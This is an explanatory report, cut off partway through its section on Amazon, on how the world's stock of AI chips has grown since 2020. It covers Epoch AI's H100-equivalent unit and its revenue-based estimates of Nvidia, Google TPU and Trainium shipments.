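# How fast the world's stock of AI chips and its inference capacity have grown since 2020

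## What is counted: AI chips, operations per second and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations used in artificial intelligence. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for drawing computer graphics. Google designs its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Amazon has Trainium. Companies install these chips in data centres, often tens of thousands to a site. At full load, a single chip draws about as much power as a microwave oven.

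The worldwide stock of AI chips limits how large a model developers can train and how many people can use it afterwards. Outsiders can estimate how fast the stock has grown since 2020, whether the growth came from more spending or from chips that do more per dollar, and how much AI output the stock can serve. No public register tracks the chips, and chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales, so they work from revenue, prices and scattered company statements. Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

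That count adds together chips of very different power, and most of this section is about the unit that puts them on one scale.

### What the chips do

A large language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. To process text, a computer multiplies large tables of these parameters by tables of numbers that represent the text. No entry in the result of a multiplication depends on any other, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can work on thousands of entries at once. An ordinary processor has far fewer of these units and would take far longer.

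Training sets a model's parameters. The chips run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust the parameters after each batch to improve its predictions. Training can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, such as an answer to a user's question. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and a token is roughly a short word or part of one. Most AI chips can do both jobs, although Google has made small, cheap TPUs aimed at inference alongside larger ones for training. A count of chips therefore does not show how much computing goes to each job.

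The usual measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. Nvidia's H100, which Epoch AI uses as its reference chip, can reach 1,979 trillion operations a second, or 1,979 teraFLOP/s, but only with eight-bit numbers.

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and the number of bits in a format determines how many different values it can express. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 16-bit number 65,536. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they use less memory and need less circuitry, and as a rough rule a chip doubles its speed each time the length halves. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, a table from a research firm that follows the chip industry, lists the H100 at 989 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 for 8-bit ones. It lists the B200, from Nvidia's next generation, at 2,250 for 16-bit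 numbers, 4,500 for 8-bit and 9,000 for 4-bit. Developers have learned to keep models accurate with shorter numbers, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

All of these are peak speeds, meaning the maker's specification for what the chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle. Real programs achieve less, because the units spend part of their time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips. SemiAnalysis runs a benchmark, described in its *About InferenceX*, that measures what chips achieve when they serve models. Nobody has such measurements for the world's stock over several years, so estimates of the stock use peak figures.

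### The H100-equivalent

Epoch AI expresses computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). The definition in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, its database of chip shipments, amounts to a one-line formula:

H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak dense 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

"Dense" excludes the higher speed that some makers advertise for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. The 8-bit operations may be on integers or floating-point numbers, since older chips such as Nvidia's A100 support 8-bit operations only on integers. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists Amazon's Trainium2 at 1,299 teraFLOP/s, and dividing that by the H100's 1,979 gives about 0.66 H100e per chip.

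Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because most readers can grasp "three million H100s" more easily than a number with 21 zeros. It chose 8-bit because it understands that 8-bit formats are now widely used for inference and, at the major laboratories, for training too. There is less public evidence about training. For Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), researchers searched technical reports and code for the training format of 837 notable models and could identify it for 272. Training in 8-bit was only beginning to appear, and would become standard around 2028 if it followed the pattern of earlier formats. But the sample probably lags behind the leading companies, because they publish the least about their training and more advanced models tended to adopt earlier formats first.

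The ratios below give the number of H100e that one chip of each type equals. They come from dividing H100e by units in the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026.

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 (a reduced chip for the Chinese market) | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| TPU v5e (a small chip for inference) | Google | 0.20 |
| A100 (Nvidia's main AI chip until late 2022) | Nvidia | 0.32 |
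| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1.00 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.33 |
| B200 and B300 (the "Blackwell" generation) | Nvidia | 2.53 |

One million H20s amount to about 150,000 H100e, while one million TPU v7s amount to 2.3 million. The strongest chip in the table has 17 times the computing power of the weakest, and a count of chips does not show this difference. Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2025 Nvidia shipped about 362,000 H20s, 329,000 H100s and H200s, and 521,000 B200s. The H20s made up 30% of these chips but 3% of their computing power.

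An estimate of the number of chips can therefore be nearly right while the estimate of their computing power is badly wrong. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about which generations of TPU Google had been buying, and when. The revision raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by about 5% and of their computing power by 36%.

Epoch AI calls the H100e an imperfect proxy, and some of its weaknesses come from the chip specifications. The figure of 2.53 for Blackwell chips is for the version that Nvidia sells in complete racks, rated at 5,000 teraFLOP/s. A standalone B200, rated at 4,500, would come to 2.27, but Epoch AI applies the higher figure to all Blackwell chips because it says the racks dominate sales. Huawei's chips are harder to convert because several specifications circulate for the same model. The Ascend 910C has no public 8-bit figure, so Epoch AI assumes twice the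 16-bit one.

A bigger problem is that the ratio leaves out other differences between chips, such as memory and 4-bit speed. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so each counts as one H100e, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of fast memory against 80 and reads it about 43% faster, which matters a good deal for generating text. The B200 and the B300 also count the same, although the B300 is 50% faster at 4-bit work (13,500 teraFLOP/s against 9,000). SemiAnalysis lists no 4-bit speed for the H100. If an H100 does 4-bit work no faster than 8-bit work, a B300 running a 4-bit model has the arithmetic speed of nearly seven H100s, but the standard conversion counts it as two and a half.

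The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit operations rarely changes a chip's H100-equivalent, because most chips run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A B200 is worth 2.27 H100s in either format. An exception is the Siyuan 590 from the Chinese designer Cambricon. Epoch AI found published figures for it of 512 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 345 trillion at 16, which make it worth 0.26 of an H100 at 8 bits and 0.35 at 16.

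Totals in operations per second, however, depend heavily on the number format. Fifteen million H100e, roughly the world total when Epoch AI opened its sales database in January 2026, is about 3.0 × 10²² operations per second at 8 bits and about 1.5 × 10²² at 16 bits. Some work on large computing clusters, including *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gives totals in 16-bit FLOP/s, so comparing them directly with 8-bit totals introduces a false twofold difference. Converting both to H100e, by dividing each by the H100's speed in the matching format, removes it.

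### Shipments, stocks and doubling times

Figures for "the world's AI compute" can refer to any of three quantities. Shipments are the chips delivered during a period, usually a quarter. The cumulative stock is the sum of all shipments to date, with nothing subtracted. The installed stock is the chips in data centres that have power and are in service.

Epoch AI's database adds up estimated shipments into a cumulative stock. It aims to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, whether or not they are running, and it does not subtract retired chips. The installed stock is smaller, because new chips may wait months for a building, a rack or a power connection, and old ones eventually break or are no longer worth the electricity they use.

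Growth rates come in two forms, a yearly multiple g and a doubling time. The conversion is

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. With g = 2.5 this gives 12 × 0.693 ÷ 0.916, or about 9 months, and with g = 3.3 about 7 months. The two doubling times sound close, but the gap compounds: after three years a quantity growing 2.5-fold a year has multiplied by about 16, and one growing 3.3-fold by about 36.

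Both multiples come from Epoch AI, and both describe the flow of new computing capacity, not the total stock. In January 2026 Epoch AI wrote that total available computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but it had fitted that trend to the H100e sold in each quarter. It published the 2.5-fold figure in October 2026 under the more exact heading of "new" capacity.

When yearly shipments multiply by the same factor every year, the cumulative stock soon grows by about that factor too, so the distinction between them matters little. It matters when growth changes pace. Suppose yearly shipments run 1, 3, 9, 27 and then only double to 54. The cumulative stock goes from 40 to 94 in that last year, a factor of 2.35. After a slowdown, the stock keeps growing faster than shipments for a while, so comparing the growth of one with the growth of the other gives a wrong picture of the change.

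Steady growth also keeps the stock young. If shipments grow by a factor g each year, the latest twelve months' shipments make up 1 − 1/g of the cumulative stock. At 2.5-fold growth that is 60%, and the latest two years together make up 84%. Epoch AI relies on this when it ignores chip retirements. Its sales estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for everyone else, but for the same reason the missing years have a trivial effect on its estimate of today's stock. Claims about growth since 2020 need other evidence for 2020 and 2021, because the estimates don't cover those years.

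### Who makes the estimates

Epoch AI maintains several datasets on AI chips, each based on a different kind of evidence. It estimates sales from company accounts, executives' statements, press reports and analysts' price estimates. A separate dataset estimates how much of the world's output of advanced silicon wafers, chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory goes into AI chips. Another uses satellite images and building permits to track the construction of large data centres and estimate their power capacity. Other datasets cover who owns the chips and who uses them. These are often different companies, since a developer such as OpenAI rents nearly all of its computing from cloud providers.

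Commercial research firms collect much of the same data for paying clients. Counterpoint Research's *Global Cloud AI CPU, GPU and Compute ASIC Tracker, July 2026* (2026) tracks shipments, revenue and average prices by vendor. SemiAnalysis publishes estimates of chip volumes and prices as well as its benchmark. These sources are not all independent of one another. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's newest chips in 2025 is based mainly on SemiAnalysis's, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

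A different method, used by *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, is to list known computing clusters one by one. Each entry is a particular machine in a particular place, but companies do not announce most of their machines. Air Street Press counts 460,904 deployed GPUs of Nvidia's "Hopper" generation, mostly H100s and H200s. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China by October 2025, so the list captures roughly one in nine. Cluster lists are therefore poor evidence of the total number of chips, though they are good evidence of where the largest machines are.

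Sales estimates cover much more of the total, but they also have gaps. Epoch AI's estimates include chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and, more recently, Cambricon. They leave out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's Gaudi and the products of start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI believes the omitted chips add up to less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It bases this partly on what it calls tacit knowledge that a maker on the scale of AMD would be hard to overlook.

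The top of most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals is about twice the bottom. Epoch is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia, which reports its AI computing revenue every quarter and has disclosed some totals that Epoch can check its results against. It is least confident in those for Amazon, and in March 2026 it cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure.

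## Estimating Nvidia's shipments from its revenue

Nvidia's chips supply more than 60% of the computing power in Epoch AI's sales database, so an error in the Nvidia estimate moves the world total more than an error anywhere else. Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter but not its chip shipments, and the revenue method converts the one into the other:

chips shipped = Compute revenue × share from hardware × share from that chip ÷ average revenue per chip

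Compute revenue comes from Nvidia's accounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute estimates the other three terms, quarter by quarter from early 2022.

### The money coming in

Nvidia's Data Center division sells all of its mainstream AI chips. Its revenue has two parts. Compute covers GPUs, complete servers, ordinary processors (CPUs) and a little software and cloud rental. Networking covers the cables and switches that join chips into clusters, and the method leaves it out. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2024 ran from February 2023 to January 2024. In billions of dollars:

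| Period | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 15.0 | 11.3 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 47.5 | 38.9 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 115.2 | 102.3 |
| Fiscal 2026 | 193.7 | about 162 |
| February to April 2026 | 75.2 | 60.4 |
| May to July 2026 | 89.0 | about 71.5 |
| August to October 2026 | 107.6 | about 86 |

Some of the Compute figures are inferred. Nvidia gave no split for 2022, so Epoch AI assumed that Compute made up 75% of data-centre revenue that year. The fiscal 2026 total combines $111.0 billion for the first three quarters with about $51 billion for the fourth. The fourth-quarter figure is inferred because Nvidia said the next quarter's $60.4 billion was up 18% from the fourth.

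The later quarters are harder to estimate because in spring 2026 Nvidia began dividing its data-centre revenue by customer. One line, "Hyperscale", covers public clouds and the largest internet companies, and the other covers smaller clouds, industry and enterprises. Neither separates chips from networking. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), which covered May to July 2026, finance chief Colette Kress said that networking revenue had grown 18% from the previous quarter. That leaves about $71.5 billion for Compute. The $86 billion for August to October assumes that networking kept its share of about a fifth. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) gives $106 billion for "Compute & Networking" in that quarter, but this is a separate accounting segment that includes networking, so dividing it by chip prices would give too many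 chips.

The next step is to subtract revenue from software and cloud rental, which was about $2 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $100 billion of Compute revenue. Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95% to 99% of Compute revenue. Nvidia's cloud service adds few chips of its own, since it mostly rents back chips that Nvidia has already sold.

### Dividing the revenue among chips

Nvidia doesn't regularly publish sales by model, but its executives discuss them on earnings calls, and Epoch AI uses these remarks to estimate each model's share. H100 revenue was "much higher" than A100 revenue by January 2023, and by that September the A100 was at the "tail end" of its life. Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 and made up nearly 70% of data-centre Compute revenue in the next quarter. Sales in China help in estimating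 revenue from the less powerful chips made for that market, such as the H20, which had $4.6 billion in sales in spring 2025, about 13% of Compute revenue.

Where the remarks don't give enough detail, Epoch AI groups chips together. It counts the H200 with the H100, and the B100, which sold little, with the B200. It also assumes zero sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre GPU from 2023, so its method counts any L40 revenue as H100 sales. One analyst had forecast $2 to 3 billion of L40 sales for 2023.

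As with Google's TPUs, an error in the assumed mix of chips distorts the estimate of computing power more than the chip count. At Epoch AI's prices, $1 billion buys about 35,000 H100s or 27,000 B200s, but the B200s amount to 68,000 H100e. Assigning the revenue to the wrong generation therefore changes the estimated computing power by a factor of almost two.

### What a chip sells for

Nvidia publishes no price list for its main AI chips. Its last flagship system with a list price may have been a server with eight A100s, which cost $199,000 in 2020, or about $25,000 per GPU. The ranges below, which Epoch AI uses, are meant to represent Nvidia's average Compute revenue per chip, which can differ from the price of a bare chip.

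| Chip | Period | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2022–2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 |
| B200 | 2024–2025 | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

The best price evidence is for the H100. In May 2023 SemiAnalysis put the eight GPUs in an H100 server at $195,000, or about $24,000 each. In March 2024 CNBC reported that analysts generally estimated $25,000 to $40,000, without saying whether that meant chips or servers. By September 2024, after a price cut, Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000, SemiAnalysis told the *Financial Times*. Several of these figures are below Epoch AI's ranges.

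Part of the reason is the server premium. Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers, so its Compute revenue also includes the price of the processors, memory boards and casing around them. The same SemiAnalysis estimate put the whole H100 server at about $270,000, 38% more than its GPUs. If Nvidia sold every GPU that way, the method would need a much higher price per GPU. But most buyers get their servers from companies such as Dell and Supermicro, or assemble them themselves. One 2023 estimate put servers packaged by Nvidia at 20% of its data-centre revenue, so parts other than GPUs would make up less than 10% of that revenue. Epoch AI accounts for the premium by widening its price ranges and shifting some of them upwards, rather than modelling it separately.

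The H200's larger memory also raises the average price. It costs Nvidia roughly $1,000 extra per chip, so buyers would pay about $4,000 more if Nvidia applied its usual gross margin of about 75%. Nvidia has never said how many of the chips in the combined H100 and H200 figure were H200s.

Blackwell is harder to price because most buyers get it in racks. The standard rack, the NVL72, holds 72 GPUs along with CPUs and networking equipment. SemiAnalysis estimated that a rack with B200s costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. The bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Part of that price goes to Nvidia's networking line and to other suppliers, so Compute revenue per GPU must be lower. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and a gross margin of 75% to 80% would put its price between $25,000 and $32,000. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief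 executive, said in March 2024 that the chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI settled on a B200 price of $33,000 to $42,000 and calls its choice of how wide to make the range "somewhat unprincipled". For the B300, which has about 100 gigabytes more memory, it added a premium of 10% to 20%.

### Two worked examples

Take fiscal 2024, the year in which the H100 took over. Assume that 97% of Compute revenue came from hardware and 80% of that from H100s, and take the midpoint of the 2023 price range, $30,700:

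$38.9 billion × 0.97 × 0.80 ÷ $30,700 ≈ 983,000 H100s

The price alone leaves plenty of room. At $27,000 per chip the answer is 1.12 million, and at $35,000 it is 862,000.

The four quarters of calendar 2023 in Epoch AI's database add up to about 889,000 H100s. But Nvidia's fiscal year ended a month later, and sales were rising fast enough for that month to matter. Replacing January 2023 with January 2024, counting each as a third of its quarter, gives about 1.05 million. The hand calculation is 7% lower than this, mostly because it uses one price and one share for the whole year, although the mix changed every quarter.

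The quarter from August to October 2025 works for Blackwell. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* gives Compute revenue of $43.03 billion. According to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call, Hopper (the generation of the H100 and H200) brought in about $2 billion and the H20 only about $50 million. After 3% for software and cloud, that leaves $39.7 billion for Blackwell. The B300 made up two-thirds of Blackwell revenue by then:

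- B200: $13.2 billion ÷ $37,200 ≈ 355,000 chips
- B300: $26.5 billion ÷ $43,200 ≈ 613,000 chips

The total is about 968,000 Blackwell chips for the fiscal quarter. Epoch AI converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming that Nvidia sells at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. Its database has 277,000 Blackwell chips for 1–26 October, the last 26 days of the 91-day quarter, which also scales up to about 968,000 for the whole quarter. Anyone who uses the same prices and shares will get the same count, so any disagreement is about the inputs.

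### How the intervals arise

Epoch AI calculates a 90% interval for each row by Monte Carlo simulation. Many times over, a program picks a random value for each uncertain input, within limits the researchers chose, and calculates the number of chips. The median result is the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the interval.

In the simulation, Nvidia prices follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the price has a bell-shaped distribution. The midpoint is therefore the geometric mean of the two ends of the price range. For 2023, this is the square root of $27,000 × $35,000, or about $30,700, the figure used above. For the last quarter of 2023, the simulation gives 422,000 H100s, with an interval from 356,000 to 501,000. The top of this interval is 1.41 times the bottom, compared with 1.30 for the price range, because the other inputs are also uncertain.

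These intervals reflect the researchers' uncertainty about their inputs, but they don't show whether the range assumed for an input is too high or too low. Errors also don't necessarily cancel across quarters, because an assumed price that is too high for all of 2025 lowers the estimated chip count in all four quarters.

### The check against Nvidia's own count

In October 2025, Huang gave totals, excluding China, of 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs. He put revenue from the Hopper GPUs at $100 billion.

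Huang's figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs counts dies, which are single pieces of silicon. Each Blackwell package, which a customer buys as one GPU, holds two dies. Small print on the slide read "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip." By the ordinary count, Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs. By Huang's count, an NVL72 rack, named after its 72 GPUs, contains 144. Treating the 6 million dies as packages would overstate shipments by about 7.6 million H100e, half of the world total that Epoch AI was publishing a few months later.

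| GPUs through October 2025, without China | Nvidia | Epoch AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.0 million | 4.3 million |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 3.0 million | 2.54 million |
| Total | 7.0 million | 6.8 million |

The totals differ by only 2% because the errors partly offset each other. The errors offset each other less in computing power, because each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100e. The model's chips come to about 10.7 million H100e and Nvidia's to about 11.6 million, so the model is about 7% low.

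The Hopper figure is a weak test of Epoch AI's model because Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit Nvidia's disclosure. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Compute revenue from Hopper was about $126 billion, which would mean 5 million GPUs at Huang's implied $25,000 per chip. A total of about 4.2 million requires an average price nearer $30,000. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the institute found a code error in January 2026 that had made its prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. Fixing the error pushed the count of H100s and H200s above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total ended almost where it had been. The adjustment is reasonable, since rounding, server parts, L40 sales and a larger software share could all explain the extra revenue.

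Nobody tuned the Blackwell estimate this way, and it is off by 15%. The stated uncertainty doesn't explain the error. Even if B200 and B300 shipments had been at their 95th percentile in every quarter, the total would be 2.97 million, which is still too low. Rounding probably doesn't explain it either, because the head of a listed company would tend to round sales down.

Epoch AI suggests several causes for the discrepancy but leaves the question open. One is that its model credited too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. At the model's prices, its estimated Blackwell shipments brought in about $100 billion, while 3 million chips would have brought in $118 billion. Making up the $18 billion difference would take about all the revenue the model assigns to Hopper in 2025. Nvidia's remarks on the split that year were fairly specific, so this can explain only a small part of the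 discrepancy.

Sales of cheaper versions cannot explain much either, because rack sales seem to have dominated. The model prices every Blackwell as part of a rack system, but a standalone B200 or a B100 costs less. If Nvidia had sold many of these, the number of chips would be higher and the computing power per chip lower.

The most likely cause is that the model's Blackwell prices are too high in general. If the $100 billion is right, 3 million GPUs sold for an average of about $33,000, compared with $39,000 in the model. HSBC's estimates also support lower prices. Its rack price works out to $36,000 per GPU with B200s and about $42,000 with B300s, or about $30,000 and $34,000 after subtracting 18% for networking, which was networking's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at the time. Nvidia also said that by April 2025 the hyperscalers were installing almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week.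 Over thirteen weeks that would be up to 936,000 GPUs, compared with the model's estimate of about 650,000 Blackwells shipped from April to June. At the model's B200 price, 936,000 GPUs would have accounted for all of Nvidia's Compute revenue that quarter, about $34 billion, even though it was still selling Hoppers. The rack figure may have been a peak rate, but it is more consistent with a lower price.

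### From October 2025 to late 2026

Huang's October 2025 totals are still the best count from Nvidia itself. The company's later figures are mostly in dollars. At the October conference, Huang also cited $500 billion of cumulative demand through 2026 for Blackwell and Rubin, the next generation (S&P Global, 2025). By March 2026 he expected at least $1 trillion from the two through 2027 (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). These sums include chips that Nvidia had yet to deliver. On the August 2026 call, Kress gave a number of chips, an additional 2 million GPUs for Amazon's cloud business, but Amazon will install them over roughly two years. She did not define a GPU when she announced the deal, so her figure may not be counted the same way as those on the October 2025 slide.

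The same method gives a rough estimate for November 2025 to October 2026. Going by the figures above, Nvidia's Compute revenue for that period was about $269 billion. Subtracting $20 billion for Rubin and 3% of the rest for software and cloud leaves about $242 billion. That is equivalent to about 5.6 million Blackwell GPUs at the B300's midpoint price, or over 7 million at $33,000. At either price, Nvidia probably shipped about twice as many Blackwells in those twelve months as it had in total before then.

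The inputs for 2026 are also less reliable. Compute revenue now includes growing sales of CPUs without GPUs. On Nvidia's August call, Kress put demand for the company's server CPUs at about $20 billion, so the old allowance of 1% to 5% for everything other than AI chips is probably too small. Nvidia was also about to ship a different kind of AI chip in volume, built for fast text generation with technology from the start-up Groq. Revenue from that chip needs a separate price and conversion to H100e. Sales of H200s to China under American export licences matter less, because they made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue from May to July.

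Memory became much more expensive in 2026, which would normally have raised chip prices. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia absorbed the cost to honour existing orders and therefore expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%. It plans new prices for the fiscal year that starts in early 2027. Prices from 2025 may therefore still work for estimating most of the Blackwells shipped in 2026, but using them for later shipments will overcount chips.

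Nvidia started production shipments of Rubin chips in August 2026, so the rows that Epoch AI generated in January 2026 contain none. Nvidia reported on 17 November that data-centre revenue from August to October was $107.6 billion, and Rubin systems brought in nearly $20 billion of it, or 18%. Kress had forecast about 20%.

The number of Rubin GPUs sold for that $20 billion depends on a price Nvidia has not published. At the B300's price of $43,000, it would be about 465,000. This is close to an upper limit, because the revenue also covers CPUs and probably networking. Kress said in August that Nvidia could earn about $40 billion per gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Rubin, compared with $25 billion with Blackwell. If revenue per GPU rose in the same proportion, to about $69,000, the quarter's Rubin shipments were nearer 290,000. Each Rubin package holds two dies, so the next total Nvidia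 announces may again be double the number of chips its customers bought.

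## Estimating the chips of Google, Amazon, AMD and Chinese makers

Nvidia sells its chips to other companies, so outsiders can estimate how many it sells by dividing its revenue by a price. That doesn't work directly for Google or Amazon, which long built AI chips for their own data centres and rented out computing time on them. Both publish few figures on chip volumes. AMD does sell its chips, but it reports the revenue together with that of its ordinary processors. For Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, published estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. Epoch AI therefore uses a different method for each maker. In early 2026, its estimate for Amazon turned out to be too high by a factor of 1.8.

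### Google: working back from Broadcom's accounts

Google designs the overall architecture of the TPU. It pays Broadcom, an American chip company, to do the detailed physical design and to order production from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Google's purchases are therefore part of Broadcom's revenue:

TPUs shipped = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × custom-chip share × Google's part ÷ average price per TPU

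Broadcom's AI revenue also includes networking chips. Its executives have said on earnings calls that custom AI chips bring in about 65% to 70% of the total. In fiscal 2024, which ran roughly from November 2023 to October 2024, AI revenue was $12.2 billion, so custom chips accounted for $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The other main buyer was Meta. Because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, Meta disclosed spending about $987 million with Broadcom. Subtracting that sum leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

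Nobody publishes what Google pays per chip, so Epoch AI starts from the manufacturing cost, which covers the processor die, the high-bandwidth memory, the packaging that joins them, the circuit board, assembly and testing. It then adds Broadcom's gross margin using price = cost ÷ (1 − margin). At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI's margin range of 50% to 65% gives prices from $2,000 to about $2,860, so uncertainty about the margin alone can change the estimated chip count by more than 40%.

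Most of the evidence on the margin comes from remarks by Broadcom's management. In early 2024 Tan said custom chips could earn margins similar to the whole company's, then about 75%. During 2025 Broadcom repeatedly said they earned less than that. The bank UBS estimated 55%, and in early 2026 Tan rejected an analyst's suggestion of 45% to 50%.

This example uses fiscal 2024 and takes Google's spending to be $7.25 billion. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates imply that about 57% of that went to the v5e (the small inference chip), 37% to the v5p (a larger training chip) and 6% to the v6e, which had just entered production.

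| TPU | Spending | Price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $4.13 billion | $2,700 | 1,530,000 | 300,000 |
| v5p | $2.68 billion | $6,000 | 447,000 | 210,000 |
| v6e | $0.44 billion | $4,100 | 106,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | $7.25 billion | | 2,080,000 | 610,000 |

Epoch AI's own rows for the same months total about 2.05 million chips. The close agreement is expected because the hand calculation uses Epoch AI's chip mix and prices.

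The mix of TPU generations is the weakest input to Epoch AI's estimate of Google's chips. Google and Broadcom say little about how many chips of each generation they make, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts. Those conversations led it to revise the estimate in January 2026. It had assumed that TPU generations overlap for several quarters, as Nvidia's do, but the experts said that production of the inference chips switches from one generation to the next with little overlap, as it did from the v5e to the v6e in late 2024. The revised estimate phases out the v5e by the end of 2024 and makes the v6e dominant by the first quarter of 2025.

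The effect on computing power was large because the v6e provides much more computing power per dollar than the v5e. At the prices above, $1 billion buys about 370,000 v5e chips (74,000 H100e) or about 244,000 v6e chips (226,000 H100e). Moving spending from the v5e to the v6e therefore triples the computing power and cuts the number of chips by a third. Epoch AI also lowered the top of its margin range from 70% to 65%, which reduced the estimated price of each TPU and pushed the count back up. The net result was the 36% rise in computing power and 5% rise in units.

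Epoch AI's price estimates for the older TPUs agree well with outside figures. Estimates for the v7, also known as Ironwood, differ more. Epoch AI's median is $12,000, the news site The Information reported the same price, and one analyst said $13,000, but a semiconductor research firm put it at $8,000. At $8,000, the same revenue would correspond to 50% more v7 chips than at $12,000.

### TPUs in 2026

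Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents (H100e), or 2.5 H100e per chip, up from about 2.1 in the second quarter. A TPU v7 counts as 2.33 H100e, so the shipments probably included some next-generation chips.

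Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists almost as many TPUs for the third quarter of 2025, about 781,000, equal to only 0.8 million H100e. In twelve months the number of chips barely changed, but their computing power rose 2.5-fold because production had moved from the v6e to the v7 and its successors. The v7 costs about three times as much as the v6e.

The revenue method is harder to apply now that Google is no longer the only TPU buyer. *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* (2026), an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, reports that Broadcom earned $16.7 billion in AI revenue from May to July 2026, 73% of it from custom chips. Broadcom had six custom-chip customers. It shipped TPU v7s to Google and Anthropic, and Anthropic overtook Google as its largest customer. It also began shipping OpenAI's first custom chip and started volume shipments of Google's TPU v8i.

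An estimate based only on Google's spending would now miss many TPUs. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had committed to more than a million, buying about 400,000 directly and renting the rest through Google's cloud. The calculation also has to separate TPUs from the chips Broadcom makes for OpenAI, Meta and others, whose orders are mostly confidential. Even in 2025, Google's share was partly guesswork. Epoch AI put it at about 90% of roughly $13 billion, and Counterpoint Research believed that ByteDance was a customer alongside Google and Meta.

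Broadcom's revenue is large enough to allow for the third-quarter figure of 800,000 TPUs. At $12,000 each, they would cost $9.6 billion, and Broadcom earned about $12.2 billion from custom chips from May to July. But the estimate looks low beside a UBS forecast, which Mint's *Nvidia and Broadcom's AI chips will go head-to-head. How they compare* (2026) gives as 3.7 million TPUs for the year, at an average price of $10,500 to $15,000. Somala and You's figures imply about 1.3 million for the second and third quarters together, which would leave 2.4 million for the other two.

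### Amazon: 2.5 million chips that became 1.4 million

Amazon's Trainium production is harder to estimate from supplier revenue than Google's TPU production, because Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs the chip, and the outside firms that help, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from it than Broadcom earns from the TPU. Amazon has published a revenue rate for its custom chips, which Schultz's *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies* puts at more than $25 billion a year, but that figure also includes its Graviton processors, which are not AI chips.

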